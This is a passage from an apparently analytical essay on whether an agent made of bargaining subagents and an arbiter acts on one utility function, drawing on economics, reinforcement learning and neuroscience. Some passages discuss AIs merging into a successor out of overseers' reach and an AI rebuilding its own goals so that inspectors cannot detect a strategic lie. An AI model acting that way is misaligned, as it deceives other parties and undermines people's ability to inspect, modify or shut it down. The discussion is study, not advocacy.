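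This is good evidence that people who choose for a mixed group don't apply one discount factor, but weak evidence that they abandon their plans. Millner and Heal object that participants made every choice only once. To test whether planners keep to a plan, an experimenter would have to pay out the first period's reward and then ask them to choose again among the remaining rewards.

*Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l’Haridon, 2016) included tests that followed people over time. Individuals in the experiments were neither patient nor consistent, but groups were patient and highly consistent, and exchanging information helped them reach stable decisions. Differences between members therefore don't make a group inconsistent in practice if the members can talk and decide together.

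### Shifts in power and changes in goals

A subagent's weight may also change because its bargaining power has changed. If the subagents have the same beliefs and discount factors, letting the weights follow power is wasteful. Suppose this is true of Alice and Bob, who receive one cake a day for two days, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If Alice has three times Bob's weight on the first day and he has three times hers on the second, she gets all of the first cake and he gets all of the second, for a total of 30 each. With equal weights on both days, they would halve both cakes and get 40 each.

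The same is true if they don't know in advance who will become stronger. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of them has three times the other's weight. Each then expects 15 from a single cake, but would expect 20 if they agreed beforehand to ignore the coin. A fully enforced plan can therefore keep the weights steady while power shifts, unless the arbiter has to raise a subagent's weight to stop it from leaving.

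A change in a subagent's goals can look just like a change in its weight. If the person in the evening example starts to rest more, her resting part may have gained influence, or it may have come to enjoy rest more. Both changes affect a weighted sum in the same way, so an observer can't tell from her choices alone which one happened.

Subagents can plan for changes they foresee. Their deal might give a fixed weight to whatever each subagent wants at the time, or bind the arbiter to their original goals. Under the second arrangement, the arbiter could end up pursuing goals that no subagent still has. Unforeseen changes are harder to handle because the plan has no instructions for them. In the extreme case, an agent that has changed so much that it has no lasting concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*.

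Millner and Heal describe a similar case in which the members themselves are replaced. A country finds oil, and each generation decides how much to extract. Some citizens want to leave more for their descendants than others do. If every generation gives the two groups the same weights and decides afresh, each will tend to overturn the previous generation's plan. Millner and Heal think this plausibly describes such decisions, since past and future citizens have no vote.

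### Fixed rules and fresh bargains

Weights can change by any amount and still be compatible with one plan if they follow a rule fixed in advance, but not if the subagents reset them by bargaining again.

Millner and Heal illustrate the difference with twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner gives them equal shares and lets them spend the money as they like. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who follows the original plan leaves Bertha's savings alone, while one who starts again with equal weights gives some of them to Ada. Neither twin has changed, and equal shares were fair the first time, but the second division undoes the first. If Bertha had expected this, she would have had less reason to save.

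A fixed rule for changing the weights doesn't guarantee an efficient plan. Alice and Bob could agree in advance to reset their weights to 1:1 every morning. That would be a single plan, but both would expect less from it than from carrying the weights over, so it wouldn't maximise any weighted sum of their expected utilities. Multiplying each subagent's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, or by its discount factor, avoids this inefficiency.

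An observer who sees only that the weights have changed can't tell whether the arbiter followed a rule set in advance or the subagents struck a new bargain. That depends on what the arbiter would have done if events had gone the other way. If the weights move to 9:1 after a red cake arrives, the change is part of the original plan if a green cake would have moved them to 1:9, but not if Alice just demanded more after the red cake arrived.

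The rule also gives the losing side a reason to abandon it. After the first red cake, Bob's weight is a ninth of Alice's, so he would do better if they started again at 1:1. Critch and Russell therefore require both sides to remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets have been settled.

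## When the arbiter can enforce only part of a deal

After the first red cake, Bob has a reason to back out of his bet with Alice. If the robot carries the weights over, he expects a utility of 18 from the second cake, because he is 90 per cent sure it will be green, in which case he will get half. If he can have the weights reset to 1:1, he expects 27. An arbiter can hold him to the plan only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 9.

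Let K be the largest penalty, measured in a subagent's own utility, that the arbiter can impose on it for leaving a deal. The subagent keeps the deal only if

what it still expects from the deal ≥ what it would get by leaving − K.

This condition has to hold at every point in the plan, whatever has happened by then. If K is very large, it always holds, so enforcement is full. If K is 0, a subagent stays only when the rest of the deal is worth at least as much to it as leaving. Between these extremes, enforcement is partial.

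Economists call this problem limited commitment. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models two households that help each other through bad harvests, with no court to enforce their promises. A household that refuses to help loses the other's help in future. It may also suffer a direct penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council, which corresponds to K.

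### How far the weights move

Ligon and colleagues proved that in an efficient deal of this kind, each situation has a range of relative weights at which both parties will stay in the deal. The weights change only when they fall outside the current situation's range, and then they move to the nearest edge of that range.

Suppose Alice and Bob share ten cakes on each of two days, and each one's utility is now the natural logarithm of the amount of cake they get. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives each a share proportional to their weight, so equal weights produce a 5:5 split. On the first morning, Alice gets an offer, good until that evening, that would let her leave and take seven cakes a day. If she leaves, the arbiter can take back one cake a day, which leaves her with six.

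| Plan | First day, Alice to Bob | Second day, Alice to Bob | Alice's total utility | Bob's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5:5 | 5:5 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| More for Alice on the first day only | 7.2:2.8 | 5:5 | 3.58 | 2.64 |
| More for Alice on both days | 6:4 | 6:4 | 3.58 | 2.77 |

Leaving would give Alice 2 log 6, or 3.58, so she rejects the first plan. She is indifferent between the other two, but Bob would rather lose one cake on each day than 2.2 cakes on one day. The efficient arbiter therefore splits the cakes 6:4 on both days, even though Alice can no longer leave on the second. This changes the weights from 1:1 to 3:2. On the second day Bob would like to return to 5:5, so the plan also requires that he has no attractive way out then.

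A standard method for maximising under a constraint gives the size of the move. The arbiter adds a bonus μ to Alice's weight and raises μ until she is just willing to stay. With weights of (1 + μ):1, she gets six cakes when μ = 0.5. If she had been willing to stay without a bonus, μ would have been 0.

The 6:4 split is wrong if the arbiter judges it afresh on the second morning with the original weights. This is typical of plans that depend on promises. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) notes that such plans don't satisfy the Bellman equation, the usual condition for solving a long problem one step at a time. The paper's method makes a step-by-step solution possible by adding a variable that records past commitments and acts as the weights in the objective. In the example, the arbiter needs to remember only "3:2" for the second day.

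Changing the weights can't preserve every deal. Suppose Alice and Bob both get the offer, and whoever leaves first takes the seven cakes a day. With a penalty of one cake a day, each needs six to stay, but there are only ten, so no split keeps both. With a penalty of two, each needs five, so only an even split keeps both.

### Deals that hold without a penalty

When K is 0, the outcome depends on how much the parties care about the future. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) showed that under an efficient deal, sufficiently patient people eventually share their risks fully, and less patient people never do.

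Ligon and colleagues use an example to show how patient two households have to be. Both have logarithmic utility and the same normal income, and in each period each has a 10 per cent chance of losing half of that income. There is no direct penalty for refusing to help.

| Discount factor per period | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|
| Above 0.965 | They eventually stop moving |
| 0.935 to 0.965 | They shift towards a household that has to help, and stay there until it needs help itself |
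| 0.855 to 0.935 | They shift in the same way, but move part of the way back when both households have the same income |
| Below 0.855 | No deal is possible, and neither household helps |

The shifts can be small. At a discount factor of 0.95, the household that last gave help gets about 51 per cent of the joint income until it needs help itself. This resembles a loan, because the household that received help pays some of it back in ordinary years. But when there is a new loss, the debt it creates replaces any earlier debts.

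Once the weights stop changing, the two households act as though they maximised one fixed weighted sum, even though nobody punishes a breach. The starting point can still affect the weights in that sum. The effect is slight in this example, because at a discount factor of 0.98 each household's permanent share must lie between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent.

Ligon and colleagues argue that the households can punish a breach without ending cooperation. They can move to the efficient deal that is worst for the household that broke its promise. The other household is then doing as well as it can, so it has no reason to renegotiate. This answers the concern that the threat holding the deal together may look empty because both households would gain by resuming cooperation after a breach.

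The model predicted consumption better than full sharing did in each of three Indian villages, based on six years of records from 106 households. It also did better than an older model in which the weights return to their starting values as soon as a temptation has passed, so the weights seem to depend on earlier temptations. The support for the exact rule is weaker. The model did not explain differences in average consumption well, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. It also left out saving, although recorded income in one village was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption.

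### The same menu and different choices

Imagine a second Alice and Bob with the same tastes and starting weights, but this Alice never gets an offer. On the second day, both pairs have ten cakes and nobody can leave. The first pair splits them 6:4 and the second pair 5:5. The pairs choose differently from the same options because the first Alice had an offer that is no longer available.

Treating the two splits as a tie doesn't help. The second pair would rather have 4.95 cakes each than switch to 6:4, and the first pair would rather have 5.95 and 3.95 than switch to 5:5. A single function u that fits both pairs would have to satisfy

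u(4.95, 4.95) > u(6, 4) > u(5.95, 3.95) > u(5, 5) > u(4.95, 4.95),

which is impossible. Nobody's beliefs or tastes have changed either, so this is a different failure of the all-problems sense from the one that a bet on the colour of a cake produces.

The one-problem sense still holds in a reduced form. Ligon and colleagues show that if nobody would leave under either of two plans, nobody would leave under an average of the two. The plans under which nobody would leave therefore form a convex set, so the frontier argument applies to them. Of all the plans under which Alice stays, 6:4 on both days has the highest equal-weight sum. So the pair's plan maximises a utility function if we treat plans under which someone would leave as unavailable.

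The two pairs may not stay different. When a party has to be persuaded to stay, the efficient plan from then on depends only on the situation at that moment. If both Alices later received an offer that took seven cakes a day to match, both pairs would move to a 7:3 split and behave identically afterwards.

A single utility function can fit the agent's choices if it ranks whole histories. It could rank 6:4 above 5:5 if Alice once had an offer, and below it if she didn't. But a function of whole histories can fit any behaviour, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out, so saying that the agent has one doesn't rule out any behaviour.

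The reply is stronger if the function may depend on only one fact about the past, the current weights, because it then yields predictions. For example, once the weights are 3:2, they should stay there if Alice gets another offer worth less than six cakes a day. But to predict when and how far the weights will move, an observer has to know each subagent's utility function, its outside option and the penalty it faces. A single utility function was supposed to make that information unnecessary. The function would also depend on an expired offer, which neither Alice nor Bob cares about for its own sake.

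### After the coin has landed

Lotteries are especially hard to enforce because they create a loser at a known moment. Ngo raised this worry about Alice and Bob tossing a coin for all the cake.

The size of the penalty determines how uneven a lottery the two can use. In the kitchen example, the kitchen can bake twelve cakes for whoever lives nearer or ten for whoever lives further away, and a fair coin decides who lives where. Utility again equals the number of cakes. Suppose that after the toss, the person who lives further away can break the deal and claim half the kitchen's time, which is worth five cakes.

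| Penalty, in cakes | Cakes for the nearer person | Cakes for the further person | What each expects before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 5 or more | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Each extra cake of penalty, up to five, raises what both expect by a tenth of a cake, although nobody ever pays the penalty.

With a penalty of two, the weights have to shift after the toss, because equal weights would give all the kitchen's time to the nearer person. At 5:6 in favour of the person further away, every division of the time scores the same, including the promised one, which gives that person three cakes. The weights therefore don't single out the promised division, and the arbiter has to remember the promise itself. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, examine this difficulty, which arises in Marcet and Marimon's method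 when the frontier has flat stretches.

If the prize is a single cake that nobody can cut, no milder lottery is available. Suppose the loser of a coin toss can insist on another toss, which is worth half a cake to them. If the penalty for insisting is less than half a cake, the loser always insists, and the tossing never settles who gets the cake.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter cancelling when it is most tempting. In the pizza contract from *Why Not Subagents?*, with a six-sided die deciding the offers, David always waives his veto and John waives his with probability 3/7. Right after they draw this lottery, a penalty of 0.1 would deter whichever of them wanted to cancel, because he would gain less than 0.05 on average. But it would not deter David if the pair had an anchovy pizza and the last offer of the day were pepperoni, because using his veto would then gain him a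 full unit. If John foresees this, the contract is worth less to him from the start.

### Whether capable agents would remove the problem

Some researchers regard incomplete enforcement as just an inefficiency, which capable agents have a reason to remove because it wastes possible gains. Without it, the agent would maximize the weighted sum of its subagents' utilities. Soares, for example, expects that sufficiently capable traders would keep their agreements without an enforcer.

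Alice and Bob would both give up something to avoid this waste. Suppose a fair coin decides which of them gets the offer to leave. Each then has an even chance of six cakes a day or four, which is worth as much to them as 4.9 cakes for certain. Both would therefore give up as much as a tenth of a cake a day for an arbiter that could hold them to 5:5. Laboratory evidence also suggests that commitment is valuable. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found in *The Political Coase Theorem* that experimental groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they had to redistribute power to use them.

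But full enforcement isn't always worth buying, even when some enforcement is. *Optimal Dynamic Risk Sharing when Enforcement is a Decision Variable* (Koeppl, 2005) models two people with fluctuating incomes who can pay for punishment in every period. Stronger punishment costs more, at an increasing rate. When full sharing would not hold by itself, they always combined some punishment with promises of more in future to whichever of them was tempted to leave, so their weights kept changing.

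Small departures from the best split barely lower expected utility, which explains the result. If a coin decides who gets the larger share, moving from 5:5 to 5.1:4.9 lowers each person's expected utility by only 0.0002, while moving to 6:4 lowers it by 0.02. The last bit of enforcement therefore adds almost no expected utility, and it also costs the most. Koeppl argues that the conclusion requires only that costs rise with the amount of punishment.

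The friction view is stronger if agents need to arrange enforcement only once. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai proposed that two AIs could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and then hand over everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only while building it, whereas traders have to keep enforcing their contracts. After the merger, neither original AI has anything left to withdraw, so K is in effect unlimited and needs no upkeep. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that AIs with this ability would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

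For the merger to work, each side must be able to verify what the new agent will do, which Ngo doubted was possible for neural networks that nobody can interpret. Neither side may keep a hidden copy or a secret reserve. One critic of Dai's view pointed out that punishment may be harder among AIs than among people, because code can copy itself and hide. Outsiders must also be unable to undo the merger. Dai noted that an AI that people can shut down or modify seemingly couldn't merge with one they can't.

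The two sides must also want the merger. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes two AIs that find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise buy 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Separately, each would try its guess and expect 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from a try, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would refuse to merge on those terms. They might accept a successor whose weights shift with the evidence, but it would not be the simple maximiser in Dai's first proposal.

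Stronger powers of commitment can also make agreement harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, warns that AIs able to bind themselves might lock in incompatible demands. If Alice and Bob each make an unbreakable promise to accept no less than seven of the ten cakes, they can't reach any deal. An arbiter prevents this if it enforces only deals they have both accepted and neither can make a binding promise before coming to it.

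These conditions are more plausible for software that can inspect and rebuild itself than for a person, whose parts cannot hand over their resources to a successor and disappear. Even where the conditions hold, the result depends on when full enforcement begins. If Alice and Bob gain it only after the first day, Alice has no reason to give back the sixth cake, and the weights stay at 3:2. From then on, they can act on one fixed weighted sum, but its weights depend on an offer that expired before they merged.

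## What the arbiter has to learn from its subagents

An arbiter that can enforce any deal still has to know what each option is worth to its subagents. Suppose its only aim is to carry out a deal to maximise the equal-weight sum of their utilities. If it has to learn those utilities from the subagents, their reports can mislead it even when they are honest.

### Honest reports that don't add up

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies an agent whose subagents learn by trial and error, each from its own rewards. For every available action, each subagent reports a Q-value, which is the total reward it expects if the agent takes that action now and then continues acting. The arbiter picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

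The result depends on what the subagents assume about how later actions are chosen. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, a learner assumes that it will choose the best action for itself at every later step, but here the arbiter makes those choices.

Suppose the person from the evening example can buy a ticket at lunchtime for an eight o'clock film, which commits her to working until eight and then resting. If she doesn't buy it, the film will sell out, and she will have to either work all evening or rest all evening.

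| Lunchtime choice | Working part's report | Resting part's report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Keep the evening open, if each part assumes it will decide | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the evening open, if both parts know the arbiter will choose work | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the reports in the second row, the arbiter keeps the evening open, then finds that each remaining option totals only 10. Both parts reported honestly, but each described the evening it would have chosen, and the two evenings can't both happen.

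A method called Sarsa fixes this by updating each subagent's Q-values from the action that the agent actually takes next. If the arbiter breaks ties in favour of work, the subagents learn to report 10 and 0 for the open evening, and the arbiter buys the ticket. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every subagent uses Sarsa, but not if they all use Q-learning. With Sarsa, all the reports describe the same future, so their expected rewards add up to the expected total reward. If the rewards and weights stay fixed, such an agent has one utility function in all three senses, because the arbiter computes the total and acts on it.

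The method works only for sums. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that non-linear ways of combining objectives break the additivity the method relies on. For example, if one subagent gains 1 today and 3 tomorrow, and another gains 3 today and 1 tomorrow, the product of their totals is 16, but the daily products add up to 6. So a Nash arbiter can't use separate reports about each step this way.

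The mistake in the cinema example can also repeat forever. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach one of two goals or stay put. Suppose each goal is worth 1 to one subagent and nothing to the other, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Each subagent reports 0.9 for staying put, because it expects to reach its own goal next. Staying put therefore totals 1.8, while each goal totals 1, so the agent stays put at every step. Adding randomness would free the donkey that starves between food and water, because its options are tied, but it doesn't free this agent, which scores staying put above either goal.

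Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in a maze game with two ghosts, 75 possible fruit positions and one subagent for each position. With a discount factor of 0.9 and subagents that each assumed it would control the player, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Subagents that predicted the arbiter's choices achieved near-optimal scores. Subagents that assumed control also achieved near-optimal scores with a discount factor of 0.4, but they did much worse than the predicting subagents when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

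To predict the arbiter's choices exactly, a subagent has to see everything that affects them. A subagent that sees only its own fruit has to guess, and the proof of optimality no longer applies. Requiring accurate reports can therefore remove much of the simplicity that makes dividing the problem attractive. Laroche and colleagues also found that a neural network learned the self-centred values more easily than the correct ones, so an agent with little experience may do better with reports that are wrong in principle.

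### Separate modules for separate needs

That may help to explain a result from simulated animals. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had four internal levels, such as water and sugar. Each level fell by 0.004 at every step and rose when the agent stood near the matching resource. The levels started at 0.5, and the agent had 30,000 steps to learn to keep them all at 5.

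One version used a single network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four shortfalls. The other used four networks, each rewarded for maintaining one level, and an arbiter that added their Q-values. Both had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network needed a long initial period of random actions to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no forced exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for each other, because a module pursuing its own need takes the others to places they would not have chosen. Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

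The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in various environments, and found that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a gain in efficiency in complex environments.

These modules used Q-learning, so they relied on the assumption that Russell and Zimdars had shown to be a mistake. The low discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single network best, probably limited the damage. The two agents also had different goals. If one level is 1 below its target and another is 2 below, the single network's reward gives a small improvement in the second level 8 times the weight of the same improvement in the first. The modules' combined rewards give it only twice the weight. The experiments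 are good evidence that separate learners can be useful, but they don't show that a modular agent maximises the same function as a unified one.

Later work supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, trained agents to find food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. A modular controller with a learned arbiter had an average score of −2,799 over six runs, compared with −3,778 for the better of two centralised controllers. The gap is about as large as the spread between the modular controller's runs. Its modules also shared one reward, so the experiment tested divided labour rather than divided goals.

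*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) gives each objective its own selfish policy. The policies bid for control, and designers can add or remove one when an objective appears or disappears. Single policies trained on all the objectives performed much worse. But a policy can bid well only if it takes its competitors' objectives into account, and a subagent that can do this may also learn to misreport.

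### When exaggeration pays

If the arbiter maximises the sum of reported utilities, the resting part can get the whole evening by tripling the utilities it reports. Resting all evening then scores 30 and the divided evening 25, so the resting part gets a true utility of 10 instead of 6. The working part can respond by tripling its own reports, and neither part has any reason to stop exaggerating.

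This trick doesn't work under Nash bargaining, because multiplying a subagent's utilities doesn't change the outcome, but a subagent can still gain by lying about its disagreement point. Suppose the resting part claims that half-working on the sofa is worth 4 to it, when the true value is 2. The arbiter then chooses a lottery with an 11 per cent chance of resting all evening and an 89 per cent chance of the divided evening. This raises the resting part's true expected utility from 6 to 6.43 and lowers the working part's from 7 to 6.25.

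In his 2025 discussion of Alice and Bob's cake, Ngo argued that the only way to find out another agent's utilities is generally to ask, and that the other agent can lie. One reader proposed solving this with the jointly supervised construction mentioned earlier, which the reader credited to Tim Freeman. It lets each side check which program the other runs.

Ngo replied that an agent could make its lie true. An AI might demand more cake by claiming that it gets very angry without cake. If the other side insists on an inspection, the AI can have itself rebuilt so that it really does get angry, and the inspectors will find nothing false. The resting part could do the same by coming to enjoy the sofa more. This would improve its bargain, and it would lose nothing because the person never ends up half-working on the sofa.

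The reader accepted that a merger couldn't safely rely on each side's current utility function. The two sides would have to work out what each had originally wanted, perhaps from records of its training, and a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deceiving as the other side puts into detecting it. Records from when the opponent was less capable don't resolve this, since a real change of goals looks much like an improved ability to hide them. He added that if the two sides could discover each other's original goals, they wouldn't need the supervised construction to do so.

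Another participant thought AIs might develop a way to open their internals to each other only if both did so. The participant compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly leaving some of each other's spies in place, so that after a false alarm the spies could report that no attack was under way. Opening their internals would stop AIs from lying about their present goals, but it would stop them from strategically changing those goals only if they did it before they had a reason to change them.

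### Paying for the truth

In economics, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make honest reporting the best strategy without any inspection. These payments, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, charge each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. The arbiter still chooses the option with the highest reported total.

With honest reports, the arbiter chooses the divided evening. Without the resting part, the working part would have had 10 instead of 7, so the resting part pays 3 and keeps a net 6 − 3 = 3. If it triples its numbers, it gets the whole evening but has to pay 10, which leaves it with nothing. Whatever the arbiter chooses, the resting part's net utility is

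its own utility + the working part's reported utility − 10.

The resting part can't affect the 10, so it does best when the arbiter maximises the true sum. The same reasoning applies to the working part, which pays 4.

To use these payments, a composite agent would need a currency that every subagent values at a constant rate. That currency would also fix the exchange rate between their utilities, which the deal's weights were supposed to do. The arbiter could not give the resting part's payment to the working part, because the working part would then have a reason to change its report to increase the payment. If the arbiter destroys the payments, each part ends up with 3, less than the 5 it could expect from a coin toss between the two extreme evenings. A fixed rebate would keep the parts reporting honestly, but the arbiter would have to set it before knowing how much it would collect.

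Subagents could also collude. If both subagents claimed that the divided evening was worth 100 to them, neither would pay anything. That would do no harm here, but two subagents could outvote a third in the same way without paying.

Payments are easier to arrange in software, where a designer can deduct them from a subagent's training reward without destroying anything of value. AIhub's *Decentralized reinforcement learning global decision making via local economic transactions* (2020) reports a proof that a suitable incentive mechanism can make a society of simple agents optimise a collective objective. A brain seems to have fewer ways to reward honesty. *Resource allocation in the brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a coordinator that can decide how much energy each brain system gets but has nothing else to offer in exchange for truthful reports.

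### Rules for an uninformed planner

An arbiter that can't verify subagents' reports or compensate subagents for them can still choose a rule under which lying doesn't help. Ngo's example is the children's rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Nobody has to report anything, but the result can be wasteful. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, which is all Alice wants, and half is vanilla, which is all Bob wants. If Alice doesn't know Bob's taste, she can protect herself by cutting two identical pieces. Alice and Bob then each get half as much of the flavor they want as an informed arbiter would have given them.

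Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, examine a similar problem within one person. In their model, one brain system has information about how rewarding consumption is at the moment, and another sets the rules without that information. If the informed system is also more short-sighted, the best rule makes the person work more in periods when she consumes more.

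Suppose a treat is worth 2 to the short-sighted system on an ordinary day and 6 on a special day, and an extra hour of work lowers its utility by 4. If treats come with no extra work, it will claim that every day is special. If each treat requires an extra hour, it will ask for one only on special days. A planner that knew which days were special could allow treats on those days and set the working hours separately, so the extra hour is needed only because the planner lacks this information.

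When the informed system feels an exaggerated pull towards the reward, the best rule is instead for the planner to set a cap and leave the person free below it. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carillo, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, states the two rules as "work more today if you want to consume more today" and "consume what you want, just don't abuse". People also use spending caps in real budgets. However, the planner has its own view of a good life, so it is more than a neutral enforcer of deals.

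The 2008 version also found that ignorance and short-sightedness together make the person less impatient about delays that are further away. Jackson and Yariv derived a similar pattern from subagents with different discount factors. So an observer who sees this pattern can't tell whether the arbiter is combining different tastes or lacks information.

### Caps that depend on other requests

The coordinator in Alonso and colleagues' model treats its subagents neutrally, in that its objective is to maximise the sum of performances on three tasks that a person does at once. One is a simple movement, and the coordinator has full information about its energy needs. The other two are mental tasks, such as following a conversation and recognising a face, and only the systems responsible for them have information about how much energy they require. Each system's performance falls with the square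 of its energy shortfall.

For example, suppose the coordinator has 10 units of energy. The movement needs 11, and its squared shortfall counts half as much as the others'. Each mental task needs anything from 0 to 10 units, with every amount equally likely. If the coordinator knew all the needs, it would give each mental system what it needs minus a quarter of the total shortage. But if it applied that formula to the systems' requests, each could gain three quarters of a unit by requesting one extra unit.

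The best rule guarantees each mental system up to 3 units. If one asks for less than 3, the other's cap rises by half the difference, and the movement gets whatever is left. A system's request never affects its own cap, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The cap is set at 3 because a system that reaches it needs 6.5 units on average, and one more unit would then help it as much as it would help the movement.

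| Needs of the two mental tasks | Energy if the coordinator knows the needs | Energy under the caps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.25 and 2.25, with 7.5 for the movement | 2 and 3.5, with 4.5 for the movement |
| 3 and 7 | 0.25 and 4.25, with 5.5 for the movement | 3 and 3, with 4 for the movement |
| 5 and 7 | 1.75 and 3.75, with 4.5 for the movement | 3 and 3, with 4 for the movement |

When the coordinator has full knowledge, performance falls short on every task whenever energy is scarce. Under the caps, the person does easy mental tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. In the working-paper version, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011) argue that this matches experiments on people doing two tasks at once. They also show that the brain could apply the rule without explicit reports, because a system signals that it needs more by using up its supply. The evidence for the model is indirect, because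 they infer that the systems have private information from the sparse connections between brain areas and don't measure what the coordinator knows.

### One objective behind different behaviour

The coordinator has a single objective throughout, but someone who knew the systems' needs would have trouble inferring it from the allocations. In the last row of the table, the energy given to the mental systems implies that the first has twice the weight of the second. In the row above, it implies that the first has all the weight, since that system gets everything it needs while the other two could still use more. No fixed weights fit both rows, and the coordinator actually gives both mental systems equal weight.

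The caps also require the coordinator to ignore some of what it learns. Once the first system has asked for 3 units and the second has reached its cap, the coordinator could raise the expected sum by cutting the first system's supply to about 0.4 units. But the systems would then learn to ask for more than they need. So full enforcement has to bind the arbiter as well as the subagents.

The frontier argument still applies if the arbiter treats choosing a rule as its decision. If honesty is best under each of two rules, it is also best when the arbiter picks one of them at random. The expected utilities that such rules can deliver therefore form a convex set, and an efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of the subagents' expected utilities over that set. This gives the composite one utility function in the one-problem sense, as long as we judge the rule before anyone knows the needs. If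 the coordinator later gained a way to measure the needs directly, it would drop the caps and divide the energy differently, even though its subagents and objective were the same.

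## Arbiters with interests of their own

The coordinator in Alonso and colleagues' model aims only for what is best for its subagents in total, but other arbiters have aims of their own. Suppose two subagents agree that an arbiter will divide ten units of energy between them to maximise √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are their shares. It should give each of them 5 units. But if it privately gives the first subagent's term double weight, it maximises 2√x₁ + √x₂. At the maximum, a little more energy adds the same amount to this sum whichever subagent gets it, so 2/√x₁ = 1/√x₂, which means x₁ = 4x₂. The first subagent gets 8 units and the second gets 2.

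| Division | First subagent's utility | Second subagent's utility | Agreed sum | Arbiter's private sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 7.07 |

This arbiter's behaviour exactly fits the utility function 2√x₁ + √x₂, which predicts that it would divide twenty units into 16 and 4, and also predicts its choice from any other menu. If the arbiter also computes that function, the composite has one utility function in all three senses, but not the one its subagents agreed on. Whether the composite has one utility function is therefore a separate question from whether the arbiter keeps the deal. An arbiter can also keep a deal without giving the composite one utility function, for example when the deal is to alternate evenings or to follow Nash bargaining.

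An observer who doesn't know the terms of the deal can't tell the biased arbiter from an honest one whose subagents agreed on weights of 2:1. Even someone who knows the terms will find a small bias hard to notice if they see only the total. If the arbiter counts the first subagent 10 per cent extra, it chooses about 5.5 and 4.5. The agreed sum falls by only 0.1 per cent, although the second subagent loses almost 5 per cent of its utility.

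### What can restrain an arbiter

If nothing restrains the arbiter, the composite has the arbiter's goal, and the subagents' interests count only as far as the arbiter cares about them.

Now suppose the second subagent can replace the arbiter with an honest one, but would lose 1.5 units by doing so. Replacement would leave it with 3.5 units, so it accepts any share at least that large, and the biased arbiter keeps its position by choosing 6.5 and 3.5. If the subagent would lose only 1 unit, the arbiter has to choose 6 and 4. The menu and everyone's tastes are the same in both cases, so no fixed utility function over divisions can single out both choices. The composite's behaviour reflects a further bargain between the arbiter and the subagents, and predicting it requires knowing how much the second subagent would lose by replacing the arbiter.

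A veto has a similar effect. If the second subagent can block the division, leaving each subagent with 3 units, the arbiter offers 7 to the first and 3 to the second. A subagent may also have leverage if it knows something the arbiter needs, because the arbiter then has to keep it willing to share.

An arbiter that favours neither subagent can still depart from the deal to keep its position. Suppose the deal splits 10 units evenly, but only the first subagent can dismiss the arbiter, and a rival arbiter has promised that subagent 7 units. To stay, the current arbiter has to match the offer, which leaves the second subagent with 3. A fee can be less harmful. If the arbiter keeps a tenth of the units, each subagent gets 4.5, and the division is still even.

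### Headquarters and its divisions

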